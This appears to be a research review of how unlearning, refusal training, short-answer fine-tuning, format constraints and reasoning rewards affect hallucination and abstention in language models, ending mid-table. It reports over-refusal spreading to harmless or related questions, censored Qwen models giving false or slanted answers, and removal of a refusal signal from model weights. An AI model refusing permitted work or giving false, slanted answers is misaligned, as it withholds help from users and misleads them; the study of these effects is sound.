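Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, tested whether unlearning makes models fabricate on unrelated subjects. They used seven methods to try to make Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct forget the famous people used by Jin and colleagues. For every method, they trained only a small set of added weights and used a single random seed.

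Two of the methods teach refusal: SFT on refusals, and preference training that makes a refusal more likely and the model's original description of the person less likely.

To measure fabrication elsewhere, they used HaluEval, a benchmark of 35,000 examples that Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of the same name. Let *R* be the non-hallucination rate on HaluEval and *A* the accuracy on questions about the people to forget. The hallucination cost is

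*C*ₕ = (*R* before − *R* after) / (*A* before − *A* after).

A ratio of 0.5 means that the model lost half a point on HaluEval for every point of forgetting. A negative ratio means that its HaluEval rate improved.

| Training | Llama, *R* | Llama, cost | Mistral, *R* | Mistral, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | – | 81.9% | – |
| Suppression, gradient ascent | 65.7% | 0.11 | 77.2% | 0.09 |
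| Suppression, negative preference optimisation | 66.2% | 0.08 | 79.5% | 0.07 |
| Refusal, SFT | 85.1% | −0.35 | 76.4% | 0.11 |
| Refusal, preference training | 91.8% | −0.44 | 71.5% | 0.43 |
| Invented passages, SFT | 38.2% | 1.09 | 70.6% | 0.77 |
| Invented passages, preference training | 44.9% | 0.47 | 33.5% | 0.97 |
| Invented answers, preference training | 45.4% | 0.40 | 56.6% | 0.49 |

(These costs follow from the accuracy figures in the paper, which prints 1.24 and 0.50 for the two Llama runs on invented passages.)

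Training on invented material lowered the rate by 11 to 48 points. This fits the research on unfamiliar facts, since an invented birthplace is new to the model, though it also contradicts the one it already learned. The invented passages also contradicted each other. Ye and colleagues found that nearly half of the pairs they compared pushed the model's weights in opposing directions, while fewer than 10% of pairs of true passages did. Llama forgot more about the targets when the inventions were consistent, but Ye and colleagues gave no HaluEval results for that set, so it is unclear whether the contradictions added to the fabrication.

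After refusal training, Llama's rate rose by 14 and 21 points, while Mistral's fell by 5.5 and 10.4. Ye and colleagues conclude that suppression and refusal training generally do not increase hallucination, but that is hard to reconcile with the Mistral figures. Preference training towards refusals lowered Mistral's rate almost as much as SFT on invented passages did (10.4 points against 11.3). The hallucination costs of those two methods differ more, mainly because the invented passages produced less forgetting.

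Part of the fall may be general damage from the training. Suppression doesn't train a model to refuse or to invent answers, yet the two models lost between 2.4 and 5.1 points after it. Mistral's 5.5-point loss after SFT on refusals is only slightly larger than the worst suppression result. The 10.4-point loss after preference training is about twice as large as that result, but preference training also makes the model's own, mostly true descriptions less likely, so it combines refusal training with a form of suppression. The experiment used one seed and had no control trained on ordinary answers, so it can't show how much of the loss the refusals caused.

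### What the HaluEval rate measures

It is also unclear whether *R* measures fabrication. Li and colleagues mainly used HaluEval to test whether a model could recognize hallucinations in text it was shown. A model could get worse at this without fabricating more.

Ye and colleagues do not describe how they scored responses. They suspect that Llama's gain came from over-refusal, which would make sense if they judged the models' own answers and counted refusals as free of hallucination. On a yes-or-no recognition task, a refusal would normally count as a failure. Their formal definition of spillover would also include refusals, because it covers any response other than the correct answer.

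If refusals counted as free of hallucination, Llama could have lowered its overall error rate by refusing more questions. That rate fell from 29.2% to 14.9% after SFT and to 8.2% after preference training. Llama would have had to refuse 49% and 72% of questions, respectively, to achieve those rates by refusing at random. Yet its accuracy on subjects related to the targets fell only from 92% to 74% and 69%. Over-refusal could therefore explain the whole gain only if Llama refused unrelated questions more often than related ones, or mostly refused questions it would have got wrong. Ye and colleagues do not report the number of refusals, which would help test this explanation.

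Under the same scoring, the Mistral result would be real evidence of spillover. Extra refusals can only lower the overall error rate, so a rise from 18.1% to 23.6% and 28.5% would mean that Mistral gave more false answers. But if the test measured recognition, Mistral might have declined to judge some of the texts. The figures give some support to the claim that refusal training raises fabrication, but do not establish it.

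Jin and colleagues provide a second check on Llama using TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, in a multiple-choice form that does not let the model decline. Refusal training lowered the score from 36.8% to 34.9% when it updated all the weights, and to 33.6% when it trained only added weights. Comparable suppression runs lost between 0.2 and 1.9 points, so refusal training did slightly worse.

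However, Llama's score on trivia questions rose from 53.5 to 59.3 and 58.2, which is evidence that the training did not damage its recall. The trivia prompts included six worked examples, which may have discouraged refusals. The same training barely changed the answers of a smaller model, Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, even about the target people, so that run provides little evidence about side effects.

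### Models trained to censor

Chinese developers train their models to avoid or reframe politically sensitive subjects, and these models both refuse questions and state falsehoods. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They asked the models 90 questions on 12 subjects, including Falun Gong and the 1989 Tiananmen protests. A judge model compared each response with reference facts drawn from an uncensored model, and the researchers counted a response as false if it contradicted at least one of those facts.

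They then tried to make the models more truthful. In honesty tuning, they trained the models on examples of honest behaviour unrelated to the censored subjects, such as admitting to an earlier deception. They also tested versions of the models after removing an internal signal associated with refusal.

| Model | Version | False responses | Refusals | Reference facts stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
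| Qwen3-32B | Original | 36.6% | 6.4% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | Honesty tuning | 32.9% | 4.1% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Refusal signal removed | 23.4% | 0.8% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Original | 45.4% | 17.6% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Honesty tuning | 37.0% | 0.9% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Refusal signal removed | 57.8% | 0.6% | 24.5% |

Before honesty tuning, both models stated falsehoods much more often than they refused. Tuning reduced both falsehoods and refusals, although the larger model's false responses fell by only about one standard deviation. The smaller model stated 52.3% of the reference facts in a typical response after tuning, up from 14.1%. The tuning examples contained none of those facts, so the model must already have known them, and damaged recall cannot explain why it had left them out.

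Removing the refusal signal made false responses less common in the larger model and more common in the smaller one, which probably gave false answers to many questions it had previously refused. The edit itself may also have done some harm. When Frank (2026) removed a signal for political sensitivity from Qwen3-8B in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, the model substituted Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen.

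These results can't show that refusal training caused the falsehoods, because Casademunt and colleagues had no version of either model from before the censorship training. The rates in the table are also too high to represent sensitive questions in general, because the researchers chose questions to bring out falsehoods. They started with 960 questions, scored Qwen3-32B's responses from 0 for false to 100 for accurate, with 50 for a refusal, and kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores. They used ten of these for development.

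The developers may also have trained the models to give false or slanted answers. Frank compared four small models on 32 Chinese-language responses each, and the results are consistent with this. GLM-4-9B, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, refused 12% of the time and made no factual errors. Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-R1-7B never refused, but 22% and 34% of their responses contained factual errors, and most followed the Chinese government's account. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini also never refused, and 19% of its responses contained errors, so some of the errors in such small models may come from gaps in knowledge.

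Frank also compared successive Qwen models. On 16 sensitive prompts in Chinese, refusals rose from 6.2% in Qwen2.5-7B to 25% in Qwen3-8B, then fell to zero in two Qwen3.5 models. Across the same models, a score for how closely the answers followed the government's account rose from 4.33 to 4.83 and then to the maximum of 5. A model can evidently give slanted answers without refusing often. But 25% of 16 prompts is only four refusals, and a slanted answer need not contain a false statement.

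Refusal counts also miss softer ways of avoiding a question. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that deflections and qualified help made up 23% of four Chinese models' answers to political questions in Chinese, compared with 2% in English.

### How far refusal spreads

Other researchers have measured how far refusal itself spreads, using harmless topics. Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2025), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, arranged 394 concepts in a hierarchy. A model trained to refuse questions about rivers should also refuse questions about the Nile, but should still answer questions about oceans or bodies of water in general. (They call this abstention.)

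For each concept, they fine-tuned models on 320 refusals and 1,600 ordinary answers. Across four models, the results were as follows:

| Questions about | Share refused after SFT |
|---|---|
| The chosen concept | 82–90% |
| Narrower concepts, which the model should refuse | 76–85% |
| Neighbouring and broader concepts, which it should answer | 22–41% |

When the target combined two concepts, such as books about people, the models refused about 52% of the questions they should have answered. Adding preference training after SFT reduced unwanted refusals for single concepts to 10–25%, but the models then refused only 49–74% of questions about the chosen concept. Vasisht and colleagues detected refusals by searching for typical phrases and did not check whether the remaining answers were true. Their results therefore show that over-refusal spread to related subjects, but not whether fabrication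 did too.

Refusals can spread much less. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) trained a model to say "No idea" about selected topics, then tested it on 400 questions about neighbouring topics, each worded in ten ways. Only 4.2% of the 4,000 responses were refusals or broken repetitions of refusal words. The rate ranged from 0.5% for questions about space missions to 9.0% for questions close to the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes. The test was lenient because the 400 questions came from the set used in training to preserve the model's ordinary answers.

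The wording of the refusals matters too. Safety training often teaches a model to begin with a stock apology and then explain the danger. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated these two parts. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 responses to harmful requests, keeping the requests the same and changing only the form of the responses. They then asked harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on one set of such questions:

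| Responses to harmful requests in training | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then explanation | 39% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% |
| One of 15 varied refusals, then explanation | 55% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then explanation | 44% |
| Explanation only | 71% |
| Explanation that names the requested action | 80% |

Removing the stock refusal made the model much more willing to answer harmless questions. It still rejected nearly all harmful requests, although on one of two tests the share it complied with rose from 2% to 6%. The thank-you message was almost as harmful as the apology, even though it contained no refusal. Kim and Kim attribute this to repeated openings, which they say encourage a model to rely on surface features of the request.

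A further experiment supports that explanation. Kim and Kim added the stock refusal only to training responses for requests that contained a particular word, such as "shoot". The model then answered 72% of harmless questions containing "shoot", compared with 88% after training on explanations alone. Its answers to harmless questions about drugs, killing and stealing changed little. Training a model to refuse some requests can therefore make it refuse others that share a word but mean something quite different. Errors also spread through shared words in Dang and colleagues' experiments on unfamiliar facts.

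Kim and Kim tested general knowledge but did not count false statements. On the MMLU exam, Llama scored 52.3% after training on refusals with explanations and 46.5% after training on explanations alone. Mistral 7B showed the reverse, scoring 46.6% with the refusals and 50.9% without them. The stock refusal greatly affected which questions the models answered, but had no consistent effect on their MMLU scores.

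## Experiments that train models on short answers and fixed formats

Kim and Kim kept the requests in their training set the same and changed only the form of the responses. Experiments on short answers rarely have such a control, because the short answers usually also contain facts the model doesn't know. Discussions of the subject also tend to run together three ways of getting a short or formatted answer:

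- Training on short answers changes the model's weights, so it can affect the response to any later prompt.
- Asking for brevity in the prompt affects only the response to that prompt.
- Constrained decoding forces a format during generation, by blocking any word that would break it.

Only training can cause spillover. Experiments with prompting and constrained decoding can suggest how a format might lead to errors, but they don't show that training on the format has the same effect.

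### Short replies to unrelated requests

Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, fine-tuned three instruction-following models of about 4 billion parameters on 9,600 question-and-answer pairs. They did this once with technical documents on energy and engineering, and once with biomedical articles published after the models' release. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the models' usual responses to general instructions averaged about 340. After a single pass through the data, the models had also become terse on tasks unrelated to the training. These are averages over the six runs:

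| Test | Task | Change in score | Median words before | Median words after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | −44.9 points | 190 | 20 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | −28.0 points | 242 | 42 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied reasoning problems | −36.0 points | 122 | 54 |
| HumanEval+ | Writing code | −30.5 points | 46 | 23 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam | −0.4 points | – | – |

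One IFEval prompt is to write a letter in all lowercase urging a friend to vote. Before training, one model wrote 155 words, all in lowercase. Afterwards it wrote only "Please go and vote in the upcoming election.", which fails the test because of the capital P. On BIG-Bench Hard, the share of responses from which the scoring program could not extract an answer rose from 6% to 45%, so much of the drop in score there came from models not following the required format.

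Scores on the four tests that required the models to write something fell by 35 points on average. On MMLU, Shi, Kou and Zhou compared the probabilities that the model gave to the listed options, so the model wrote nothing, and its score barely changed. The MMLU result is evidence against widespread damage to recall. It is weaker evidence about facts close to the training material, since Dang and colleagues found that such damage mostly affects facts that share wording with that material.

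None of these tests measures fabrication. The one-sentence letter fails its task but contains no false claim, and a 20-word reply can fit fewer false claims than a 190-word one. The training could have reduced the number of false claims while increasing the share of claims that are false, or reduced both.

Shi, Kou and Zhou also compared 60 models fine-tuned by various methods. The models whose responses shrank most generally lost the most accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.84 on three of the tests. Length does not fully explain the losses, because responses much longer than the original model's also failed more often, and one method that preserved the length of the mathematics solutions still lost 4.3 points on them.

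### Learning the facts without the terse style

The models might have got worse because they learned new facts or because they picked up a new manner of answering. The remedy that Shi, Kou and Zhou propose helps to separate these. Before fine-tuning, the original model answers 9,600 general instructions, and the researchers save its responses. During fine-tuning, the model learns the new facts while a penalty keeps its next-word probabilities on the saved responses close to those of the original:

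total loss = loss on the new answers + 0.25 × average divergence from the original model

The divergence is the same Kullback–Leibler measure used in the blind-guess calculation. The researchers then varied which text they applied the penalty to, or replaced the penalty with ordinary training on saved responses.

| Text used to preserve behaviour | New facts learned | Mean loss on the five tests | IFEval response length, relative to original |
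|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 points | 28.1 points | 11% |
| The new factual answers themselves | 14.0 | 20.6 | 19% |
| Text the original model wrote without any prompt | 15.6 | 9.2 | 62% |
| Another source's answers to the instructions, ordinary training | 15.7 | 7.5 | 74% |
| The original model's answers, ordinary training | 15.0 | 3.1 | 82% |
| The original model's answers, with the penalty | 15.5 | 2.4 | 85% |

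(The second column is the rise in the share of questions about the new facts that the model answered correctly.)

All six versions learned about the same amount, but their losses on other tasks ranged from 2.4 to 28.1 points. Learning the facts therefore does not by itself ruin a model's other abilities. The loss depended on whether training also kept the model answering general instructions in its usual way. The second row is not quite a fair comparison, because the factual answers are so short that the penalty applied to only about a tenth as much text.

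Having the original model rephrase the training answers before training also helped. The mean loss fell from 28.1 to 11.5 points, and the model still learned most of the facts (12.7 points against 15.2). This is close to the missing control because it changes the form of the answers more than their content. But rephrasing changes vocabulary and sentence structure as well as length, so it doesn't isolate the effect of brevity.

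The facts were also mostly new to the models. For the biomedical set, the researchers required each original model to answer fewer than 30% of the questions correctly. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on short answers containing only familiar facts. Those models kept nearly all their well-known facts, but the experiment did not test general instructions.

### Questions the model used to decline

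Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring fabrication in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions with short answers, and tested it on FalseQA, whose unanswerable questions rest on false premises. (An invented example is "Why do fish build nests in clouds?") The original model often declined to answer such questions. The fine-tuned model declined far less often and gave plausible but false answers instead.

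They used two measures. The refusal gap is the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines minus the share of answerable ones that it declines. F1 combines the precision *P* of the model's refusals with their recall *R* on unanswerable questions:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A model that refuses too much can still get a misleadingly high F1. If half the questions are unanswerable, a model that declines every question has 50% precision and 100% recall, which gives it an F1 of 66.7% but a refusal gap of zero.

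Shi, Wang and colleagues retrained the fine-tuned model on "I don't know" examples, and its honesty recovered substantially within 60 training steps. This is their first piece of evidence that the model could still recognize questions it could not answer. They argue that relearning this ability from nothing would take longer, but they did not measure how long a model that had never learned to abstain would need. In their main comparison, this kind of retraining raised F1 on FalseQA from 56.5% to 68.6% but narrowed the refusal gap from 23.3 points to 20.9, so the model declined more questions without getting better at choosing which ones.

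The second piece of evidence comes from probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. Shi, Wang and colleagues trained probes to tell answerable FalseQA questions from unanswerable ones, and the probes were accurate at every layer of the fine-tuned model. Probes trained on the original model also worked on the fine-tuned model without adjustment. The fine-tuned model therefore still represented the distinction in much the same form when it answered a question it should have declined.

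It is less clear what distinction the probe detected. A probe could succeed by detecting odd combinations of words, such as fish and clouds, and not the limits of the model's knowledge. In Wu, Zhou and colleagues' robot study, classifiers that saw only the text of a question predicted most abstentions. FalseQA's questions also differ from the case that matters most for guessing, an ordinary question whose answer the model doesn't know.

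### Restoring selected neurons

Shi, Wang and colleagues then tried to repair the model by undoing part of the fine-tuning. Their method has four steps:

1. Using 128 examples of honest behaviour and 128 from the new task, score how much each neuron matters to each. The score *s* is the average squared gradient, a measure of how sensitive the loss is to the neuron's weights.
2. In each layer, select the half of the neurons with the highest *s*(honesty) × log[*s*(honesty)/*s*(task)]. These matter for honesty but not much for the task.
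3. Among the layers, pick the 40% in which fine-tuning changed those neurons most, and reset them to their original weights. This affects about a fifth of the model.
4. Adjust the reset weights to compensate for the changes that remain elsewhere, so that the layer's output on the honesty examples stays close to the original model's.

Accuracy on HotpotQA hardly changed, at 30.3% compared with 30.65% before the repair. The refusal gap widened on four of the five tests of honesty:

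| Test | Unanswerable questions | Gap after fine-tuning | Gap after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | False premises | 23.3 points | 17.6 points |
| NEC | Concepts that do not exist | 13.8 | 35.8 |
| RefuNQ | Search queries that call for refusal | 17.1 | 38.0 |
| KUQ | No known answer | 50.1 | 62.0 |
| SelfAware | No definite answer | 51.1 | 59.8 |

The exception is FalseQA, where F1 rose from 56.5% to 68.3% as the gap shrank. If half of the FalseQA questions are answerable, these figures imply that the fine-tuned model declined about 50% of the unanswerable questions and 26% of the answerable ones, while the repaired model declined about 89% and 71%. The repair reduced wrong answers to false-premise questions largely by making the model decline most questions, including answerable ones.

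The researchers also tested parts of the method separately. These are averages over the five tests:

| Version | F1 | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 52.0% | 31.1 points |
| Random neurons reset | 54.2% | 23.0 |
| Random neurons reset, with compensation | 65.4% | 36.3 |
| Selected neurons reset | 66.0% | 33.1 |
| Selected neurons reset, with compensation | 72.8% | 42.6 |

Selecting the neurons clearly helped, but resetting them without compensation widened the gap by only two points. Compensation accounts for much of the improvement. Because it uses honesty examples to adjust the weights, it may teach the model something as well as restore what it had. Shi, Wang and colleagues put the overall recovery at about a third of the lost honesty. The results support the view that fine-tuning suppressed abstention without erasing the information behind it, at least for some kinds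 of question.

These results don't show that short answers suppressed abstention. HotpotQA supplies an answer to every question, so the training data contained no examples of abstention. It probably also contained many facts unfamiliar to the model, since the fine-tuned model got fewer than a third of the test questions right. The blind-guess account predicts that training on that combination makes a model abstain less, whatever the length of the answers.

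Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, found a similar drop in abstention after much lighter training. They fine-tuned three models with one pass over 2,500 questions with short answers. The prompt asked for a short phrase both before and after training, so a change in instructions cannot explain the result. The table shows how many of 1,805 search-engine queries each model declined to answer.

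| Model | Declined before | Declined after LoRA training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 106 (5.87%) | 3 (0.17%) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 98 (5.43%) | 3 (0.17%) |
| Mistral 7B | 68 (3.77%) | 5 (0.28%) |

Accuracy on these queries rose by 0.4 to 3.1 points across the models and the three versions of low-rank training tested. Refusals fell by more than that, so the trained models probably gave wrong answers to some of the questions they had previously declined. The original models already attempted about 95% of the queries, so such wrong answers could add only a few points. The same confounds apply, because this training set also contained an answer to every question, including those whose answers the model did not know.

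### Brevity by prompt and by training

Evidence that brevity causes falsehoods often comes from experiments that vary the prompt. *Phare* (2025), a benchmark from the testing company Giskard, compared neutral instructions with instructions to be concise. Models were worse at resisting misinformation when told to be concise. The change significantly affected 11 of the 17 models, and performance fell by up to 20%. The proposed explanation is that correcting a false claim takes more words than going along with it. Dora (2025) presented the first results for Giskard in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* and reported that leading models gave authoritative-sounding answers with invented details, particularly when handling misinformation.

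The benchmark changed only the instructions, so a model given the neutral prompt again would return to its earlier behaviour. Training could have the same effect if a model that learns to be brief also leaves out corrections.

Fine-tuning had made wrong answers easier to detect. To test whether the short format alone explained the improvement, Hu and colleagues ran a control in which they prompted the original Llama 3.2 3B to answer briefly instead of fine-tuning it. They put short example answers in the prompt, ten for the trivia and search queries and five for SQuAD, in which the answer appears in a supplied passage. One detector uses semantic entropy, which measures disagreement among repeated answers and which Tjandra and colleagues used to place their labels. The detector's accuracy is the chance that it gives a wrong answer a higher score than a right one, with 0.5 for random scoring.

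| Questions | Version | Mean answer length, tokens | Standard deviation of length | Detector accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search queries | Original | 11.9 | 5.0 | 0.701 |
| Search queries | Examples in prompt | 10.9 | 9.0 | 0.675 |
| Search queries | LoRA training | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.741 |
| Trivia | Original | 7.1 | 4.3 | 0.815 |
| Trivia | Examples in prompt | 5.9 | 4.4 | 0.807 |
| Trivia | LoRA training | 4.7 | 1.6 | 0.853 |
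| SQuAD | Original | 9.3 | 4.7 | 0.715 |
| SQuAD | Examples in prompt | 4.2 | 2.4 | 0.767 |
| SQuAD | LoRA training | 6.0 | 2.9 | 0.805 |

On trivia and search queries, the examples shortened the answers a little but did not make them more uniform, and the detector did slightly worse. Training made the answers shorter and more uniform, and the detector improved. Hu and colleagues conclude that the detector's gains follow the uniformity of the answers, and that on these questions only changing the weights made the answers more uniform.

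The control is not a close match, because the examples shortened answers to search queries by only one token on average, while training more than halved their length. On SQuAD, where the prompt produced short, uniform answers, it also produced over half of the detector's improvement, so format may matter more than the other two sets suggest. But a prompt with short examples doesn't reproduce everything that training on short answers does, which makes prompt experiments a poor substitute for training experiments. The control also tests how easy errors are to spot, not how often they occur. The refusal counts cover the original and trained models but not the prompted one, so it is unknown whether short examples alone would have stopped the model from declining.

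### Answering first and justifying afterwards

Some formats put the answer before the explanation. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied how answering first can turn one error into several. They gave GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set was about whether a number was prime, another about whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and the third about whether a list of flights connected two cities.

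Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. A model produces each token with a fixed amount of computation, which is too little for problems such as tracing a route through a dozen flights. The first word is therefore often a guess. Once it is on the page, the model treats it as part of the text to continue, and a coherent continuation has to defend it. GPT-4, for example, denied that 9,677 was prime and then offered 13 × 745 as its factors. (The product is 9,685.)

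The researchers extracted the false claims from such explanations and asked the same model about each one in a new conversation. ChatGPT identified 67% of its false claims as wrong, and GPT-4 identified 87%. Most of these fabrications did not come from missing knowledge or damaged recall, because the model gave the right answer once the earlier mistake was no longer in the conversation.

The error rates themselves are less informative. Every number in the first set was prime, and the right answer to every question in the other two sets was "No", so a model that tended to start with the wrong word would get almost every question wrong. GPT-4 got only 16.6% right, compared with 39.9% for ChatGPT, which was generally the weaker model.

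When asked to think step by step, the models answered every senator question correctly, and their error rates fell to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors involved a false claim that it could recognise as false when asked about it separately. A mistake in an early step could lead to others, just as a wrong first word did.

Zhang, Press and colleagues did no fine-tuning, but they suggest that models answer before explaining because people usually do, and that models pick up the habit from instruction training. If so, training on examples that put the answer before the explanation could increase fabrication even when every fact is familiar to the model, because it would have to guess the answers to problems that need working out. Training on answers alone is different, because a model that wrongly answers "No" and stops has made one error without inventing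 an explanation to support it. It could still invent one if a user then asked it to explain.

Later models still have trouble recovering from an early error. *PHRBench* (2026) tested how 18 models reason when their context already contains a hallucination. The false content consistently lowered performance across four domains. Larger models corrected it more often, but correction remained relatively rare. The benchmark does not measure how often current models commit to a wrong answer in their first word, and models that reason at length before replying have less need to commit that early.

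### Formats imposed during generation

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured what a required format costs in accuracy. They gave ten models problems in mathematics, science and logic, and asked for answers as free text or in one of four formats, such as JSON, a common way of passing data between programs. In some runs the format was only a request in the prompt. In others, constrained decoding also enforced it, so that

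probability of a word ∝ the model's own probability × 1 if the format allows the word, or 0 if not.

The table gives average changes from free text, with the models writing no separate reasoning beforehand.

| Model | Accuracy with free text | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 points | −8.0 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
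| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

For the six open models at the top, most of the loss of accuracy came from requesting a format rather than enforcing it. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 already had it before any enforcement. The formatted responses were usually shorter, by a median of 162 tokens, and answers changed from right to wrong most often when a response was much shorter or much longer than the free-text version. Shi, Kou and Zhou saw the same pattern after fine-tuning.

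Letting a model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second step recovered most of the loss. The models could evidently still solve the problems, but did less of the necessary reasoning when they had to format the answer at the same time.

The three newer closed models lost no accuracy when the prompt only requested a format. A fixed format therefore does not always make a model less accurate, although Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether training specifically on formatted output made these models robust. Enforcing a format other than JSON could still make GPT-5.4 nano less accurate. On mathematics problems in XML, its accuracy fell by 59 points, and it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues suspect that its training on structured output concentrated on JSON and did not carry over to other formats.

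These wrong answers to algebra problems are failures of reasoning, not invented facts. The formula does suggest that enforcing a format could cause fabrication, though the experiment did not test this. Suppose a model asked for the year of an event gives "I don't know" a probability of 60%, 1912 a probability of 25% and 1913 a probability of 15%. If the format accepts only a year, the probabilities of 1912 and 1913 rise to 62.5% and 37.5%, and the model has to guess. Its knowledge and weights are unchanged, and adding an "unknown" option to the format would remove the problem.

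### Rewarding shorter reasoning

Pressure to be brief can also accompany more abstention. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. When a problem lacked a crucial number, these models typically identified the omission within the first quarter of their reasoning, then carried on and often made up a value.

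The researchers used reinforcement learning with a reward that discourages this:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × *a* − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n*

Here *a* is 1 if the model responds correctly, which can mean abstaining, and 0 otherwise. The reasoning has *n* sentences, and *k* is the number of the first one that identifies missing information. Suppose *k* is 10. A model earns 0.92 if it abstains after 12 sentences, 0.63 if it abstains after 40, and 0.13 if it guesses after 40.

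For comparison, they trained some copies of the same four models with a reward for correctness alone, and other copies with a reward for correctness minus a penalty for length.

| Reward | Tokens of reasoning, unanswerable questions | Tokens of reasoning, answerable questions | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 1,261 | 1,055 | – |
| Correctness only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −2 points |
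| Correctness and length penalty | 243 | 275 | −9 points |
| Correctness and efficient reasoning | 591 | 689 | −3 points |

All three rewards increased abstention on unanswerable questions. With the efficiency reward, reasoning became 44% shorter on average. (The paper gives the average gain in abstention as 14.7% in its summary and 17.5 points in its results.)

Shorter reasoning probably did not produce the gain, because the correctness reward also achieved one while barely changing the length. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and every reward gave credit for abstaining on them. The length penalty was a severe test of whether shorter reasoning increases guessing. It cut reasoning on unanswerable questions by about 80%, and the models still guessed less than before, though they gave more wrong answers or unnecessary abstentions on answerable questions. The penalty applied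 to the reasoning, not the final answer, and the test questions came from the same benchmarks as the training questions. Within those limits, training that favours brevity did not push models towards guessing when it also rewarded them for admitting that a question could not be answered. HotpotQA and the other short-answer datasets gave models no examples of unanswerable questions.

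## Comparisons of models before and after a training stage

Most of the experiments so far trained a model on one narrow dataset. Developers train on many kinds of data in several stages, and some publish the model as it stood after each stage, called a checkpoint. Comparing checkpoints shows the net effect of realistic training, such as whether the model abstains more often afterward. It doesn't show which part of the training caused the change, because one stage can introduce new facts, short answers, refusals and a different tone at once. The best of these studies therefore repeat a stage with only one part changed.

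### Abstention at each stage

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Seventeen already existed, and the researchers made the other three by deleting necessary information from mathematics and science exam problems. The questions cover six situations, including false premises, events too recent for the model to know about, and missing details. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight.

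Their main measure is abstention recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. They applied it to Tülu 3, a series of openly published checkpoints built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. These are averages over the datasets, with accuracy measured on answerable questions:

| Checkpoint | 8B, accuracy | 8B, abstention recall | 70B, accuracy | 70B, abstention recall |
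|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42% | 44% | 50% | 49% |
| After SFT | 65% | 43% | 70% | 57% |
| After preference training | 74% | 53% | 79% | 67% |
| After reinforcement learning | 75% | 51% | 79% | 66% |

Over the whole process, both models became more accurate and abstained more often when they should. SFT left the smaller model's recall almost unchanged and raised the larger model's by eight points. However, recall fell on questions with missing details, most sharply during SFT. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few such questions, but they did not test this by adding some.

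They also argue that the final stage harms abstention because it rewards answers that a program can check. This training may have some effect, but in these models the loss was only one or two points, a small part of the gain from preference training.

Meta post-trained the same base models using a different process. Its Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has a recall of 66%, compared with 51% for the finished Tülu model of that size. At 70B, Meta's model is slightly lower, at 64% compared with Tülu's 66%. The effect of post-training on abstention evidently varies, even for a given base model.

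These figures measure abstention, not fabrication. The benchmark counts several kinds of response as abstentions, including asking for clarification, correcting a false premise and setting out several points of view. A model that picks one reading of an ambiguous question has therefore failed to abstain, but it may not have said anything false. The judge model agreed with human labels 88% of the time, and its instructions included the correct label for each question, which could have biased its judgments. Both problems apply to every checkpoint, so they affect the comparisons less than the absolute rates.

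### Reasoning training and reasoning itself

Abstention fell much further in models trained to write out their reasoning. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two such models with the ordinary models that their developers had started from:

| Original model | Reasoning version | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|---|
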